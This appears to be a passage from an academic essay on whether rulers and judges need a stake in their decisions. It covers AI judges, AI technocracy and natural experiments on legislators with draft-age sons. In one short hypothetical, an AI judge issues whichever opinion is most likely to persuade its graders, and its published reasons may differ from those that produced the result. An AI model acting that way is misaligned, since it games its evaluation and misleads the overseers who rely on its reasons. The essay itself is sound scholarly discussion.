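Under English law a woman can be guilty of rape only as an accomplice. A woman judge who sentences a rapist could therefore never have committed his crime, but hardly anyone thinks this makes her unfit to try him. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can agree, because they ask that judges be vulnerable to the process and effects of judgment, not to every charge. She could be tried in the same court on a different charge and go to prison for as long. Even a judge who would never break the law could be falsely accused.

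That answer works by describing the judge's vulnerability in general terms, which is harder when a ruling can affect only some people. In 1987 a male judge in Washington, D.C., authorised a hospital to perform a caesarean on Angela Carder, who was about six months pregnant and dying of cancer. The baby died within hours and Carder two days later. In 1990 an appeal court held that the patient's wishes should decide in virtually all such cases. It cited a Pennsylvania case in which the court had refused to force a man to give bone marrow to his dying cousin. If the question is whether a court may order surgery on one person for the benefit of another, the ruling could also apply to a male judge.

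Whether roles are reversible can thus depend on how we describe the case, and people may disagree about the description for the same reasons they disagree about the verdict. A judge who thinks pregnancy is unlike anything else won't accept the comparison with bone marrow. We also can't make the description as general as we like. A court can order a company to delete a program, but that doesn't put the program in a defendant's position.

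One could say instead that the male judge might have been born a woman, the kind of possibility the veil of ignorance relies on. But a monarch might also have been born a peasant, and a high-caste judge into a low caste. If accidents of birth count, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson lose the comparison that makes their argument persuasive, but if such accidents don't count, male judges fail the test whenever a case depends on what is special about pregnancy.

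Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could accept that result and call for more women on the bench, since they already admit that courts often fall short. That would restore half of the reversal, because a woman in Carder's position could have been the judge, even though a male judge could not have been in hers. With a machine as judge, neither would be possible. But the appeal court's solution in 1990 was to leave the decision to the patient wherever it could, rather than to find a judge who could become pregnant.

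The opposite problem arises when a human signs what a machine has decided. She passes the test, but the arrangement still seems to defeat the test's purpose. Ebrahimi Afrouzi notes that judges in many jurisdictions already issue some automated judgments, such as payment orders, by copying them from software. The European Union's AI Act states in its preamble, which has no binding force of its own, that final judicial decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, doubts that this is enough. People who supervise machines tend to defer to them, and she uses the legal scholar Andrea Roth's term "false humanization" for the mistaken belief that any human involvement is a sufficient safeguard.

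The signer could go to prison like anyone else, but her vulnerability has no influence on the decision because she didn't make it. Pasquale invokes an old principle of American administrative law, from *Morgan v. United States*, that the one who hears a case must be the one who decides it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could similarly apply their test to whoever actually exercises judgment. The EU's Court of Justice did something like this in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender takes the final step.

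It is often hard to tell whether a judge or the machine advising her is exercising judgment. If she has approved 10,000 of its recommendations in a row, she may have stopped reading the files, or the machine may have been right every time. Requiring her to consider every case from scratch would remove the doubt, but as Ebrahimi Afrouzi points out, it would also make the machine redundant.

### How remote a reversal can be

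How likely the reversal has to be depends on what it is for. If it is meant to motivate judges to take care, the odds matter a lot. Suppose a judge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever being falsely charged with burglary, and a conviction would send her to prison for three years. Even if the courts convicted everyone charged, her expected loss would be under three hours in prison. Her reputation and the prospect of a higher court overturning her decisions probably give her much stronger reasons to be careful.

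If the prospect of role reversal is meant to make judges sympathetic, the odds of it happening may matter less than whether judges can imagine being in the other person's position. Almost any judge could become disabled tomorrow, yet van Grunsven cites a finding that employers won 92% of court cases in the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect. Weak claims and narrow legal definitions may explain much of that figure, but it gives little support to the idea that the prospect of reversal creates sympathy by itself.

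The argument from self-rule doesn't depend on how likely a judge is to stand trial. It requires only that no rule or rank puts her beyond the reach of the courts, so an honest judge who will almost certainly never be tried still meets the requirement. But the possibility of role reversal doesn't count if her status, rather than good luck or good conduct, keeps her from being tried. If prosecutors never charge anyone from the families that supply a country's judges, those judges are in much the same position as the monarch, even if the law allows them to be charged.

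The monarch's immunity is a privilege that people gave him and could take away, whereas a program is by nature unable to go to prison. If the monarch is objectionable because of that privilege, the comparison doesn't extend to machines. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson therefore have to say that he is objectionable because he judges others on terms he will never live under himself. But that is also true of the farmers' warden, and the farmers have little reason to mind as long as they set the schedule and can dismiss her.

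## The case that competence is enough

The farmers could accept a warden without fields because they had hired her and could dismiss her. Suppose instead that she appointed herself and nobody can remove her, but every farm does better under her schedule than under any the farmers drew up. On the competence view, she has a right to give orders because the right to rule comes from good results. Elections and appeals are worth having only if they lead to better decisions. Many people would call her useful but deny that she has this right. Lazar, who also rejects the competence view, cites the philosopher Richard Arneson as a defender of it.

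The competence view has a humane argument behind it. In the home-care example, the panel of residents wrongly refuses 500 more people than the official from abroad. A defender of the view can argue that those 500 people go a year without help, and that it is little comfort to them that a neighbour made the mistake.

### Orders that help people follow their own reasons

Joseph Raz developed a careful version of this idea, the normal justification thesis, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an official normally has authority over a person if that person would better follow the reasons they already have by treating the official's orders as binding than by deciding for themselves what to do.

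Suppose a farmer has reason to take enough water for his crops and to leave enough for the farms downstream. He gets this wrong on 20 days in every 100 when he follows his own judgement, and on 5 when he follows the warden. If he obeyed her only when he agreed with her, he would always be doing what he thought best, and would still be wrong on 20 days. Raz concludes that her order should replace the farmer's own weighing of the reasons, which is what distinguishes an order from advice.

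On this account, it doesn't matter that the warden has no fields unless that affects how often she is wrong. An expert can have full authority with nothing at stake, even if the farmer with the most to lose has none.

The thesis applies to each person separately. A farmer who used to be a hydrologist and gets it wrong on only 2 days has no reason to defer to the warden, unless a schedule works only if everyone follows it. The thesis also requires the warden to judge better than each farmer, but not better than other possible wardens. If two strangers arrive with different schedules, both better than anything the farmers could devise, both seem to qualify, and the farmers need some other way to choose between them, such as a vote.

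*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* counts Raz among the philosophers who base legitimacy on results, and offers a counterexample to such views. An excellent investor who cares about a friend who spends impulsively, and who is sure to manage the friend's money better, still has no right to take over the friend's accounts. Raz had an answer, because he limited his thesis to cases where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. That limit protects the friend, but it does less to protect an applicant for home care. She could never have decided her own application, so the official isn't taking that choice away from her.

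### Rule by the knowledgeable

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares voters with jurors. If jurors ignore the evidence and convict a man, he has a complaint even if he was guilty. Brennan thinks people have a similar right to competent, good-faith decisions from anyone who may take their liberty or property by force, including an electorate. But one vote among millions almost never changes the result, so voters gain very little by studying tax policy, even though tax laws will affect them. If he is right, a stake in the outcome doesn't make people careful when they have hardly any influence over it.

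Brennan therefore favours experimenting with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. A country could let people vote only if they pass a test, or give extra votes to those who do. In another version everyone votes, takes a quiz on basic political facts, and gives details such as income and race. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and the estimate decides the result.

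David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them. He denies that this gives those people the right to rule. A dietician may know what her neighbour should eat without having any right to decide his meals. Estlund thinks that power over people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. He also raises what he calls the demographic objection, that a voting test would give more power to some social groups, who may have biases that nobody has noticed.

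Brennan replies that his argument requires only that incompetence disqualifies people from power, not that knowledge entitles them to it. This claim is more modest, but it doesn't explain why voters who pass the test may rule the people who failed. Similarly, if we take the car keys from a drunk driver, the sober passenger still needs the owner's permission to drive.

Estlund holds that competence is necessary for the right to rule but not sufficient. Tossing a coin would treat everyone equally, but he argues that a democracy must make better decisions than a coin toss would to have authority.

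### Having no stake as a qualification

Knowing the right answer doesn't help much if a decision maker has a reason to give a different one. Deuteronomy warns that "a gift doth blind the eyes of the wise", a line that Esenberg traces through to modern law in *If You Speak Up, Must You Stand Down*. Roughly 1,500 years ago, the great compilation of Roman law declared that nobody should be a judge in their own case (Orth 2023). Someone who thinks competence is enough can therefore treat having no stake as part of competence.

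American federal judges must withdraw from a case whenever their "impartiality might reasonably be questioned", even if nobody has proved that they are biased. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) describes this rule and its main exception. In 2002 a West Virginia jury returned a $50 million verdict against a coal company, and in 2004 the head of the company spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court. Benjamin refused to withdraw from the company's appeal and joined a three-to-two majority that overturned the verdict. In 2009 the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that he should not have taken part, without finding that he was actually biased.

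Madison extended the rule to lawmakers in *Federalist* 10. A law about private debts, he wrote, is a case between creditors and debtors, and the legislators who decide it belong to one side or the other. He warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge, and relied on the size of the republic rather than on finding legislators without interests. A large republic would contain so many competing interests that no single one could easily form a majority. This argument doesn't settle whether people should prefer disinterested lawmakers if they could get them. But in *Federalist* 57 he wanted lawmakers to share the people's interests, so he probably wouldn't have been satisfied with lawmakers who had none.

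The rule also disqualifies people with an interest in a case without qualifying everyone else to judge it. Millions of strangers have no interest in a dispute between a tenant and her landlord, but that does not entitle any of them to decide it.

### What impartiality costs

Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the rule against judging one's own case "a misleading half-truth". He argues that public law often lets officials judge the extent of their own power, and often should. Legislators draw electoral districts and set their own salaries. Courts that review laws also decide how far judicial power extends.

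Some of these arrangements are unavoidable, because somebody has to settle the last dispute about who has which powers. Orth concludes that North Carolina's supreme court has no authority to disqualify one of its own justices from a case. If so, justices must judge their own impartiality when it is in doubt. When a case concerns the pay of all federal judges, every judge who could hear it has an interest in it. The courts then apply what Bayer calls the rule of necessity, "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." In 1920 the Supreme Court exempted a federal judge's salary from income tax, which looks like the self-dealing that the rule against judging one's own case is meant to stop. The Court abandoned that ruling in 2001.

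In other cases officials could follow the rule, but Vermeule argues that doing so can mean losing expertise, independence or institutional energy. A board with no ties to medicine would be impartial about surgeons, but might not be able to tell a surgeon's mistake from bad luck. If the president set the pay of Congress, its members would no longer judge their own worth, but they would have a reason to please the president.

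Excluding decision makers who have a stake can also deprive people of representation. According to *Taney discussion of income tax from AUC notes* (2026), several senators at Andrew Johnson's impeachment trial in 1868 argued that the rule against judging a case in which one has a stake is why the Constitution has the chief justice preside when a president is tried. The vice-president, who normally presides over the Senate, would become president if the Senate convicted. In 1868 there was no vice-president, and Senator Benjamin Wade of Ohio was next in line. Some senators thought the rule should bar him too, but that would have taken away half of Ohio's votes. Wade took part and voted to convict, and Johnson survived by one vote.

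Vermeule thinks impartiality is one of several things that contribute to good decisions. If he is right, having no stake helps decision makers in some offices and hurts them in others. His argument therefore doesn't undermine the competence view, which can accept whatever combination works best.

### An AI judge

Choosing an impartial person to decide often means giving up some expertise, because people who know a subject well tend to have ties to it. A program might know as much tax law as any accountant without having clients. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argued that we should accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuade us as often as those of human judges, whatever goes on inside it. He expected that such a judge would neither seek promotion nor worry about keeping its job. If we found its sentencing decisions wiser and more compassionate than a person's, he would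 not object that it can't feel the loss of liberty. On his view, role-reversibility (having judges who could themselves be judged) would be worth having only if it improved the results.

In Volokh's proposed test, the program and perhaps ten average judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads them without knowing which ones the program wrote. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. It would start by drafting opinions for human judges to check. Courts would promote it once those judges rarely had to change its drafts, as a law firm promotes an associate.

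He adds that the program must give reasons, that engineers must protect it well enough from hackers and from litigants who find glitches in it, and that the United States would have to amend its constitution. He suggests that human evaluators, whom voters or politicians could choose, run the test again every three years and replace the program if something better is available. A council of people could review the most divisive questions, such as abortion.

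Volokh's AI judge needs much more than competence to hold office. It holds office because people with the constitutional power to appoint it have tested and chosen it, and they can choose another. He makes a good case that appointing a competent program could be sensible, but that doesn't show that competence gives the program a right to the job.

The test also measures persuasiveness, and a persuasive opinion can be wrong. Volokh imagines a program that writes the best opinion it can for each possible result, then issues the one most likely to persuade. Suppose it could win over 90% of retired judges with an opinion for the tenant and 88% with an opinion for the landlord. It would find for the tenant and do very well on the test, but the panel's approval would be poor evidence that the tenant was right, since the panel would have approved the opposite result almost as readily. Volokh trusts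 experienced judges to resist manipulation, and asks how we could call a judge bad if it keeps persuading us. We might call it bad if we read the opinion it didn't issue and found that one nearly as persuasive.

His separate test for finding facts avoids this problem. The organisers would use recorded testimony from cases in which they already know who was lying, perhaps from evidence that emerged later. They could then count how often the program and the human judges were right.

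### An AI technocracy

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, goes further and considers letting AI make policy. His argument has three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental values, and finding out what those values are is the first purpose of politics.
2. It should adopt the policies that do best by those values.
3. In some scientific, technical and economic areas, AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies.

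Sætra infers that AI should have the power to make policy in those areas, while people decide society's goals. He calls this a technocracy, or rule by technical experts. His third premise was hypothetical, and he said that the AI of 2020 could not support such a system.

Sætra tests the argument by imagining a society that discovers a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. The box takes in goals and limits and produces policies, and in rigorous tests it does far better than human experts, though nobody can work out how. He thinks no particular group would have reason to object to its rule, because no humans made it. He also suggests that AI's lack of a morally corruptible nature is an advantage over politicians.

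However, most companies that make real AI systems want to profit from them. Sætra accepts that putting AI in power partly means putting its makers in power. He therefore requires supervision, a backup in case the system fails or people want to use it less, democratic control over society's goals, and either the makers or a human council to hold responsible.

If the council's members can't follow the system's reasoning, they can only compare results with goals. That may be good enough for traffic lights, but the results of a pension reform may take forty years to appear. The line between goals and means is also less clear than the scheme requires, as Sætra partly recognises when he says that technical issues are political too. A program told to reduce both road deaths and journey times has to decide how much delay to accept for each life saved.

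According to the University of Oslo's page for one of his lectures, Sætra argues that people who value human involvement in politics may therefore need new and stronger arguments for it. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) offers one such argument, that a liberal state depends on officials with different incentives and judgments who can resist from within. A tax inspector may refuse to harass the president's opponents because she is ashamed to do it or afraid of prison. A program with nothing to lose would refuse only if somebody had built it to, and the people giving the order might be able to rebuild it. This argument favors officials who have something to lose because of the results they produce, so it would favor disinterested programs if those proved harder to misuse than people.

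### Authorising a better ruler

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines an AI called Landru that makes better policy than politicians and responds faster to what the public wants. Politicians come to adopt whatever it proposes, and a referendum eventually gives it control of all policy decisions. Slater thinks the citizens have lost something even though the policies are better, because they no longer authorise the policies they live under. He compares them to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer can feel wronged even if she was about to order the same furniture.

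The comparison is less helpful after the referendum. Slater concedes that an assistant with general permission to make such decisions doesn't wrong the employer, though she may feel that something is missing. So Landru's citizens have a weaker complaint than they would if someone had imposed it on them without a vote. Slater proposes letting AI draft policies if citizens can understand them well enough to authorise them, perhaps by a vote. This resembles Rousseau's arrangement with his outside lawgiver, but without the appeal to the gods.

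Citizens may struggle to keep that power over a ruler they believe is wiser than they are. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation among relative equals, and asks who would be qualified to resist a judgment that everyone considered superintelligent. Citizens might keep the legal right to dismiss Landru but never feel entitled to use it. On this argument, great competence can weaken a ruler's claim to legitimacy.

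### Whether the governed can tell

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* adapts Estlund's argument against epistocracy to rule by algorithm, and locates the problem in the opacity of algorithmic decisions. Volkov's *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity makes power illegitimate only when it leads to violations of rulers' obligations and the public's rights against them. A minister who hides her reasons, for example, breaks a duty to the public. Algorithmic decision makers don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that standards designed for human rulers apply to them somewhat less strongly. On his view, critics of rule by algorithm need a different argument, though this doesn't show that such rule is legitimate.

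One answer is that the duties remain with the people who use the system. A minister who owes claimants an explanation still owes it after she hands their files to a program that owes them nothing. Volkov's argument is more troubling for a system like Landru, which may have no minister responsible for it. But even there, being exempt from a ruler's duties doesn't give anyone a ruler's rights. For example, a ten-year-old has none of a judge's duties, but that isn't a reason to let her try cases.

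Lazar bases his objection on what citizens need, not on what the decision maker owes. Under his publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those in power have a right to it and are using it properly. He imagines a state that uses power for good ends but prevents citizens from finding out whether it has the right to do so or follows proper procedures. Its citizens couldn't hold it to account. He thinks they also wouldn't be its equals, even if it treated them fairly, because people who can't tell whether others treat them as equals don't have an equal relationship with them.

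In another of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up a can you didn't drop, but she can't prove her appointment. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her authority. This shows that an appointment has to be public, but a town could publicly appoint a program whose reasoning nobody understands. Lazar needs a further argument to rule that out, so he compares such a community to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope. Even if everything happens to go well, that person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are good.

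Lazar wants officials to make the right decision for the right reasons, and to be able to show which rules and evidence they used. Volokh's AI judge may fail this requirement despite its polished opinions, because its published reasons need not be the ones that produced the result. Volokh acknowledges this, and adds that human judges often can't say with confidence why they decided as they did. Lazar doesn't demand an explanation of every decision, since people can also check a system as a whole, and he accepts that an overwhelming moral need can occasionally justify using power without meeting these standards.

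The competence view has its own publicity requirement, which Raz added in a 2006 article. He argued that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they could follow good guidance only by luck. He thought a long record of success could be enough to show legitimacy, even if nobody understood how the authority succeeded. But people can judge such a record only if they agree on what counts as success.

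### Agreed measures and disputed goals

Competence can occasionally give someone the right to command without being appointed. An engineer who sees a bridge starting to collapse may order drivers off it, and they should obey her. Everyone involved wants the same thing, she knows how to achieve it, and there is no time to ask anyone. Her authority ends once the police close the road.

When there is more time to choose and people agree on how to measure success, competence is a very strong reason to appoint someone, though it usually doesn't give them power without an appointment. If a town wants accurate flood warnings, it can compare each forecaster's warnings with the floods that followed. It would need an unusual reason to choose the less accurate forecaster, and would have hardly any reason to care whether the better one lives on the flood plain. The same is true if the forecaster is a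 program. But the town still has to be able to check the record and switch forecasters if the warnings get worse.

A program that advises courts on whom to detain before trial looks similar, because officials can count its errors. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants would commit a crime if released. On a strict setting, the program detains 160 of the 200 and 240 others who would not. On a lenient setting, it detains 110 of the 200 and 90 others. The lenient setting is correct about 820 people and the strict one about only 720. But the strict setting prevents crimes by 50 more people and needlessly detains 150 more. Anyone who thinks a released defendant's crime is more than three times as bad as a needless detention should prefer the strict setting, even though it makes more mistakes. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* uses a similar choice to show that reasonable people can disagree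 about how to set such a system.

Greater accuracy would make this conflict smaller, and a perfect program would remove it. Until then, an expert can tell the public what harm to expect from each setting, but can't show from the record that preventing one person's crimes justifies three needless detentions. Raz's thesis helps little here, because the dispute is about which reasons people have and how much those reasons matter. A defender of the competence view could say that some people know the right answer to moral questions too. Estlund could accept that and still deny that they may impose that answer on others.

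*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses the related question of whether experts or the public should decide what values AI systems follow. Steingrüber and Baum think the stronger objection to expert control is that it coerces people illegitimately, rather than that it gives experts illegitimate authority. That objection works only if AI can coerce its users, and if a democratic decision would justify the coercion where an expert's would not. The first condition is doubtful for someone who can close a chatbot, but not for a defendant whom a judge jails on a program's advice.

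Many decisions contain both kinds of question. In the home-care example, all 10,000 applicants were eligible, so everyone could agree that a refusal was a mistake. In a real scheme, somebody must first decide whether an applicant whose daughter already helps her each morning should qualify. The official's low error rate is a good reason to let him apply whatever rule the citizens adopt, but it gives him no more right than anyone else to decide how much help they should expect from the daughter.

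## Natural experiments on officials

On the competence view, whether officials should have something at stake depends on how a stake affects their decisions. This effect can be hard to isolate. A legislator with children in public schools may vote for bigger school budgets because her children would benefit, or she may have chosen those schools because she already believed in them. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule gives a stake to some officials but not to similar ones.

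### Sons of draft age

In four twentieth-century wars, the United States drafted men but not women. A child's sex is a matter of luck, so luck determined which legislators had a child at risk. McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017), in *No Kin In The Game*, used this to test whether members of Congress vote differently on conscription when their own children could be drafted. They found 248 roll-call votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974, and could tell which side favoured the draft in 140. The 2,287 legislators who took part in those votes had 5,737 children, whom the researchers traced mainly through census records and obituaries.

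It wasn't always obvious which side of a vote favoured the draft. The researchers learned from newspapers that isolationists backed a 1917 amendment that would have let the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days. They backed it because the original bill would have drafted men without first calling for volunteers.

The main comparison covers 103 votes and 1,427 legislators with a child of about draft age. These legislators supported conscription 58% of the time. Having a son of that age rather than a daughter lowered support by 7 to 11 percentage points. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that belonging to the president's party raised support by 11 points. The other 37 votes were about changing the draft ages, and legislators with sons in the affected age groups were 8 to 11 points less likely to vote for a wider draft.

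The danger to any one son was fairly small. About 0.2% of the men who registered for the draft in these wars died in battle, and legislators' sons often had ways to avoid combat. By one estimate cited in the study, only a quarter of eligible men in privileged groups served during the Vietnam War. Even a small danger can evidently influence officials, at least when it threatens their children.

The draft's upper age limit allowed another test. McGuirk and colleagues compared legislators whose only son was just young enough for the proposed draft with those whose only son was just too old. Support for conscription was 18.8 points higher when the son was too old, though the estimate is imprecise and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 34 points. Support did not jump in this way among legislators with one daughter when she passed the same age, so people don't seem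 to simply become keener on conscription as their children grow up.

### What happened when the danger passed

The researchers also followed individual legislators over time. Legislators were about 12.7 percentage points more likely to support conscription one year after their youngest son passed the age limit than one year before.

This result helps to explain why having a son at risk changed a father's vote. The father might have learned what conscription does to families, perhaps from his son's friends and their parents, or he might just have wanted to keep his son out of the war. He would still know anything he had learned after his son became too old to serve, so McGuirk and colleagues infer that legislators acted from self-interest. McGuirk told Tufts Now that a politician's ideology was unlikely to change over such a short period, whereas what he personally stood to lose from war certainly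 did.

Their other votes support this reading. On more than a thousand measures unrelated to the draft, legislators with a son at risk were as likely as their colleagues to side with Congress's best-known hawks, which suggests that the risk had not turned them against war in general.

The increase in support varies more from year to year than the figure of 12.7 suggests. In the detailed results, support is 12.5 points higher one year after the son passes the limit, 3.5 points higher after two years, about 12 after three and less than 7 after four. If self-interest had suddenly stopped mattering, the increase would probably be steadier.

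Another possible explanation, between learning and self-interest, is that people can know something and stop thinking about it. A father who worried about the draft every day while his son was eligible may have given it little thought afterwards, without forgetting anything or calculating his own advantage. In that case the stake did make him more attentive to a real harm, but only while his son was eligible. This is a reason to doubt that a ruler's past hardships can replace a present stake. A minister who was once unemployed may know what unemployment is like and still give it little weight when she votes on benefits.

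Future danger seems to have mattered a great deal, though. The gap of 7 to 11 points comes mostly from legislators whose sons were up to four years below draft age. They were 9 to 11 points less likely to support the draft than legislators with daughters of the same age. For legislators with sons old enough to be drafted, the gap was only 2 to 5 points and could be due to chance. McGuirk and colleagues suggest that this gap is small because legislators with grown-up daughters often had sons-in-law at risk. This is plausible because legislators who had only daughters supported the draft less when those daughters were of draft age (61% of the time, compared with 67%).

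Locke argued that lawmakers will take care over laws they must later live under. His argument depends on lawmakers looking ahead, and these legislators did respond to a risk still some years away.

McGuirk and colleagues call the legislators' motive a private incentive, but unlike a bribe, it was an interest that legislators shared with millions of other parents of draft-age sons. Madison seems to have had something like this shared exposure in mind in *Federalist* 57, when he wanted laws to apply to lawmakers and their friends. But having a draft-age son also set a legislator apart from citizens who had nobody at risk and wanted a larger army to defend them.

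### Daughters and convictions

Having a son at risk seems to have changed legislators' votes without changing their beliefs. Some researchers have argued that having daughters changes both. In *Female Socialization*, Washington (2008) compared members of Congress who had the same number of children and found that each daughter made a member more likely to vote liberally, particularly on reproductive rights. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that the effect was similar in both parties, and that Washington suspected legislators think about how their votes will affect people they know.

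Washington's finding has not held up well. A University of Chicago press release, *Having daughters might not move politicians' votes on women's issues* (2023), describes two later studies. Mia Costa and colleagues found no effect of daughters between 2007 and 2017. One possible explanation was that party loyalty had become so strong that family no longer made a difference, in which case daughters should have mattered more in earlier, less partisan decades. Donald Green and colleagues tested this by examining 20 Congresses, starting in 1981. They reproduced both earlier results, but daughters made members more liberal only in the period that Washington "happened to study". They concluded that daughters have no appreciable effect on legislators' votes.

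The conscription study is less open to this objection, because it covers more than half a century and the estimated effect of having a son is negative in both world wars and the Cold War.

Federal judges may provide better evidence of changed convictions, since they have no voters to please. In *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, Glynn and Sen (2015) studied 224 judges on the US Courts of Appeals and nearly 1,000 cases concerning gender. Among judges with the same number of children, those with at least one daughter voted in a more feminist direction than those with only sons. Above the Law, a legal news site, reports a difference of 7% for having at least one daughter and 16% for having one daughter rather than one son. Republican appointees accounted for most of the difference. The design follows Washington's, and her result did not hold in other periods, which is a reason for caution here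 too.

Glynn and Sen consider several explanations. A judge might learn from his daughter what it is like to be pregnant at work or complain of sexual harassment. In that case the first daughter should make the most difference, and women judges, who already know much of this, should change less than men. Or a judge might want to protect his daughter from discrimination she could face. He might then also become harsher towards criminals who could threaten her.

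These explanations are harder to separate than in the case of conscription. A son eventually becomes too old for the draft, which removes the father's stake but leaves his knowledge intact, whereas a daughter reaches no comparable age. If judges with daughters decide differently only because of what they have learned, a stake isn't necessary, since a childless judge might learn the same things from colleagues or from hearing enough cases. But if a judge is protecting his own daughter, he has the kind of motive that the rules on impartiality try to keep out of court.

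### School boards and their neighbourhoods

School board members decide which schools serve which neighbourhoods, and these decisions can affect the value of their own homes. In North Carolina, members earned only $1,800 to $6,300 a year for serving in 2017. In *Selection Into Public Service* (2022, revised September 2025), Billings, Macartney and colleagues investigated whether board members' neighbourhoods benefit from their election.

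The researchers compared candidates who narrowly won a seat between 2006 and 2016 with candidates who narrowly lost. Because a close result depends largely on luck, house prices near winners and losers should have changed in similar ways if winning office had no effect. For each candidate, the researchers compared neighbourhood house prices in the four years after the election with prices in the years before. They defined a neighbourhood as a census block group, which usually has between 600 and 3,000 residents.

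Across all candidates, prices rose 3.4% more near winners than near losers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Billings and colleagues separated candidates by party registration, they found that among those not registered as Democrats, prices rose 6.8% more near winners than near losers, or 8.5% more without adjusting for other differences. The paper's introduction gives a more cautious figure of up to 6%. There was no such rise near Democratic winners.

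Billings and colleagues found no sign that better schools explained the rise. Near the non-Democratic winners, test scores, teachers' experience and the schools' contribution to students' progress did not clearly improve. But the share of white students at the local middle school rose by 1.8 percentage points compared with schools near losing candidates, while the shares of black and Hispanic students fell. The school also began to take more of its students from richer and whiter areas. The researchers had no yearly maps of attendance zones, but they infer from students' addresses that boards had redrawn the zones.

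Redrawn zones probably don't account for the whole price rise. Earlier research found that house prices fall by 2% to 10% when a school's minority share rises by 10 percentage points. On those figures, a 1.8-point fall in minority share would raise prices by less than 2%. Billings and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest buyers may have expected further improvements to the schools.

The estimates for the two groups of candidates are uncertain enough that the difference between them could be chance, so the study also does not show that Democrats are public-spirited and Republicans are not. There was no clear effect for Republicans on their own, which suggests that candidates registered with no party contributed much of the rise.

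Members may not have been trying to enrich themselves either. Billings and colleagues count anything that leaves a member better off as a private return, whether or not the member intended it. About three-quarters of the contests were for seats representing part of a district, and a member who wins advantages for the voters who elected her is arguably doing her job. But these areas contained 16 block groups on average. The researchers could not detect a price rise even in the other block groups closest to the winner's home, so the benefits were oddly concentrated if members were serving their constituents.

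The study compares neighbourhoods whose residents gained power with neighbourhoods whose residents narrowly missed it. All the members had a stake because they lived in the districts they governed, so the study can't show whether an official from another state would have drawn fairer zones. Such an official would have had no house to protect, but might also have cared less whether the district's schools were good.

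School board members all have some interest in the district's schools as a whole because they live there, and each has an added interest in the school that serves her own street. Voters like candidates who use the public schools, but having children in those schools can lead a member to favour her children's school over others in the district, as well as making her care about public education. A board can only move richer students into one school's zone by taking them from another's.

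### Which votes were right

A 10-point fall in support for conscription is an improvement only if conscription was a bad idea. McGuirk and colleagues conclude that politicians who don't bear the costs of war are more likely to support it, but they say in an appendix that it is unclear whether legislators with sons at risk or those with daughters served voters better. Legislators with daughters may have given too little weight to the costs of the draft, and legislators with sons too little to its benefits.

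The researchers also estimate that, if every member of Congress had had a son of draft age, 30 of the 88 votes in their main sample that went in favour of conscription would have gone the other way. These include the Senate's votes in 1970 against a plan to end the draft by paying soldiers more and in 1971 against withdrawing entirely from Southeast Asia. The estimate assumes that everything else would have stayed the same, including which measures came to a vote.

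Having more legislators with draft-age sons could have helped to end the Vietnam War sooner, which many people would now welcome, but it could also have left the country less prepared for the Second World War. In August 1941, four months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the House voted 203 to 202 to keep draftees in the army for an extra 18 months. A few more members with draft-age sons could have changed the result and sent much of the army home.

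Re-election is one possible measure of which legislators did better. During the First World War, legislators with draft-age sons were about 28 percentage points less likely to win re-election than those with daughters of the same age, although this figure comes from only 229 legislators. McGuirk and colleagues think the legislators with sons lost votes by opposing the draft when it was popular. There are no polls from the time to confirm its popularity, but senators who were about to face the voters seem to have supported the draft more than their colleagues did. By the Cold War the draft had become unpopular, and having a draft-age son no longer hurt a legislator's chances of re-election.

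If good representatives do what their voters want, then having a stake made legislators worse at their job in the First World War. But the government was censoring the press and running a large propaganda campaign, so the draft's popularity is poor evidence that it was wise or that better-informed voters would have supported it.

Even if everyone agreed on which votes were correct, they could still disagree about who was entitled to cast them. A senator with no children had the same authority to vote on the draft as a senator with three sons in uniform, because both had won elections. Someone who thinks this was unfair to the men they drafted needs a moral argument, and one came up in Congress in April 1917, when Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed an amendment that would have made members of Congress subject to the draft. Frank Clark of Florida supported him, saying it would be cowardly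 to declare war and send young boys to fight "while our precious hides are exempt". Like the Capitol cleaner, Clark objected to the exemption itself. The House rejected the amendment by 130 votes to 86.

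## Experiments on unaffected decision makers, human and machine

Natural experiments can only compare officials who have more at stake with officials who have less, because even a legislator with no children of draft age has voters to please. In a laboratory, researchers can remove the stake completely. They pay one person, whom economists call a spectator, a fixed fee to divide money among strangers, and compare her choices with those of people who will receive some of the money. The sums are small and the participants are mostly students or online workers, so these experiments are better evidence about what people consider fair than about how well officials do their jobs.

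### Behind the veil and outside it

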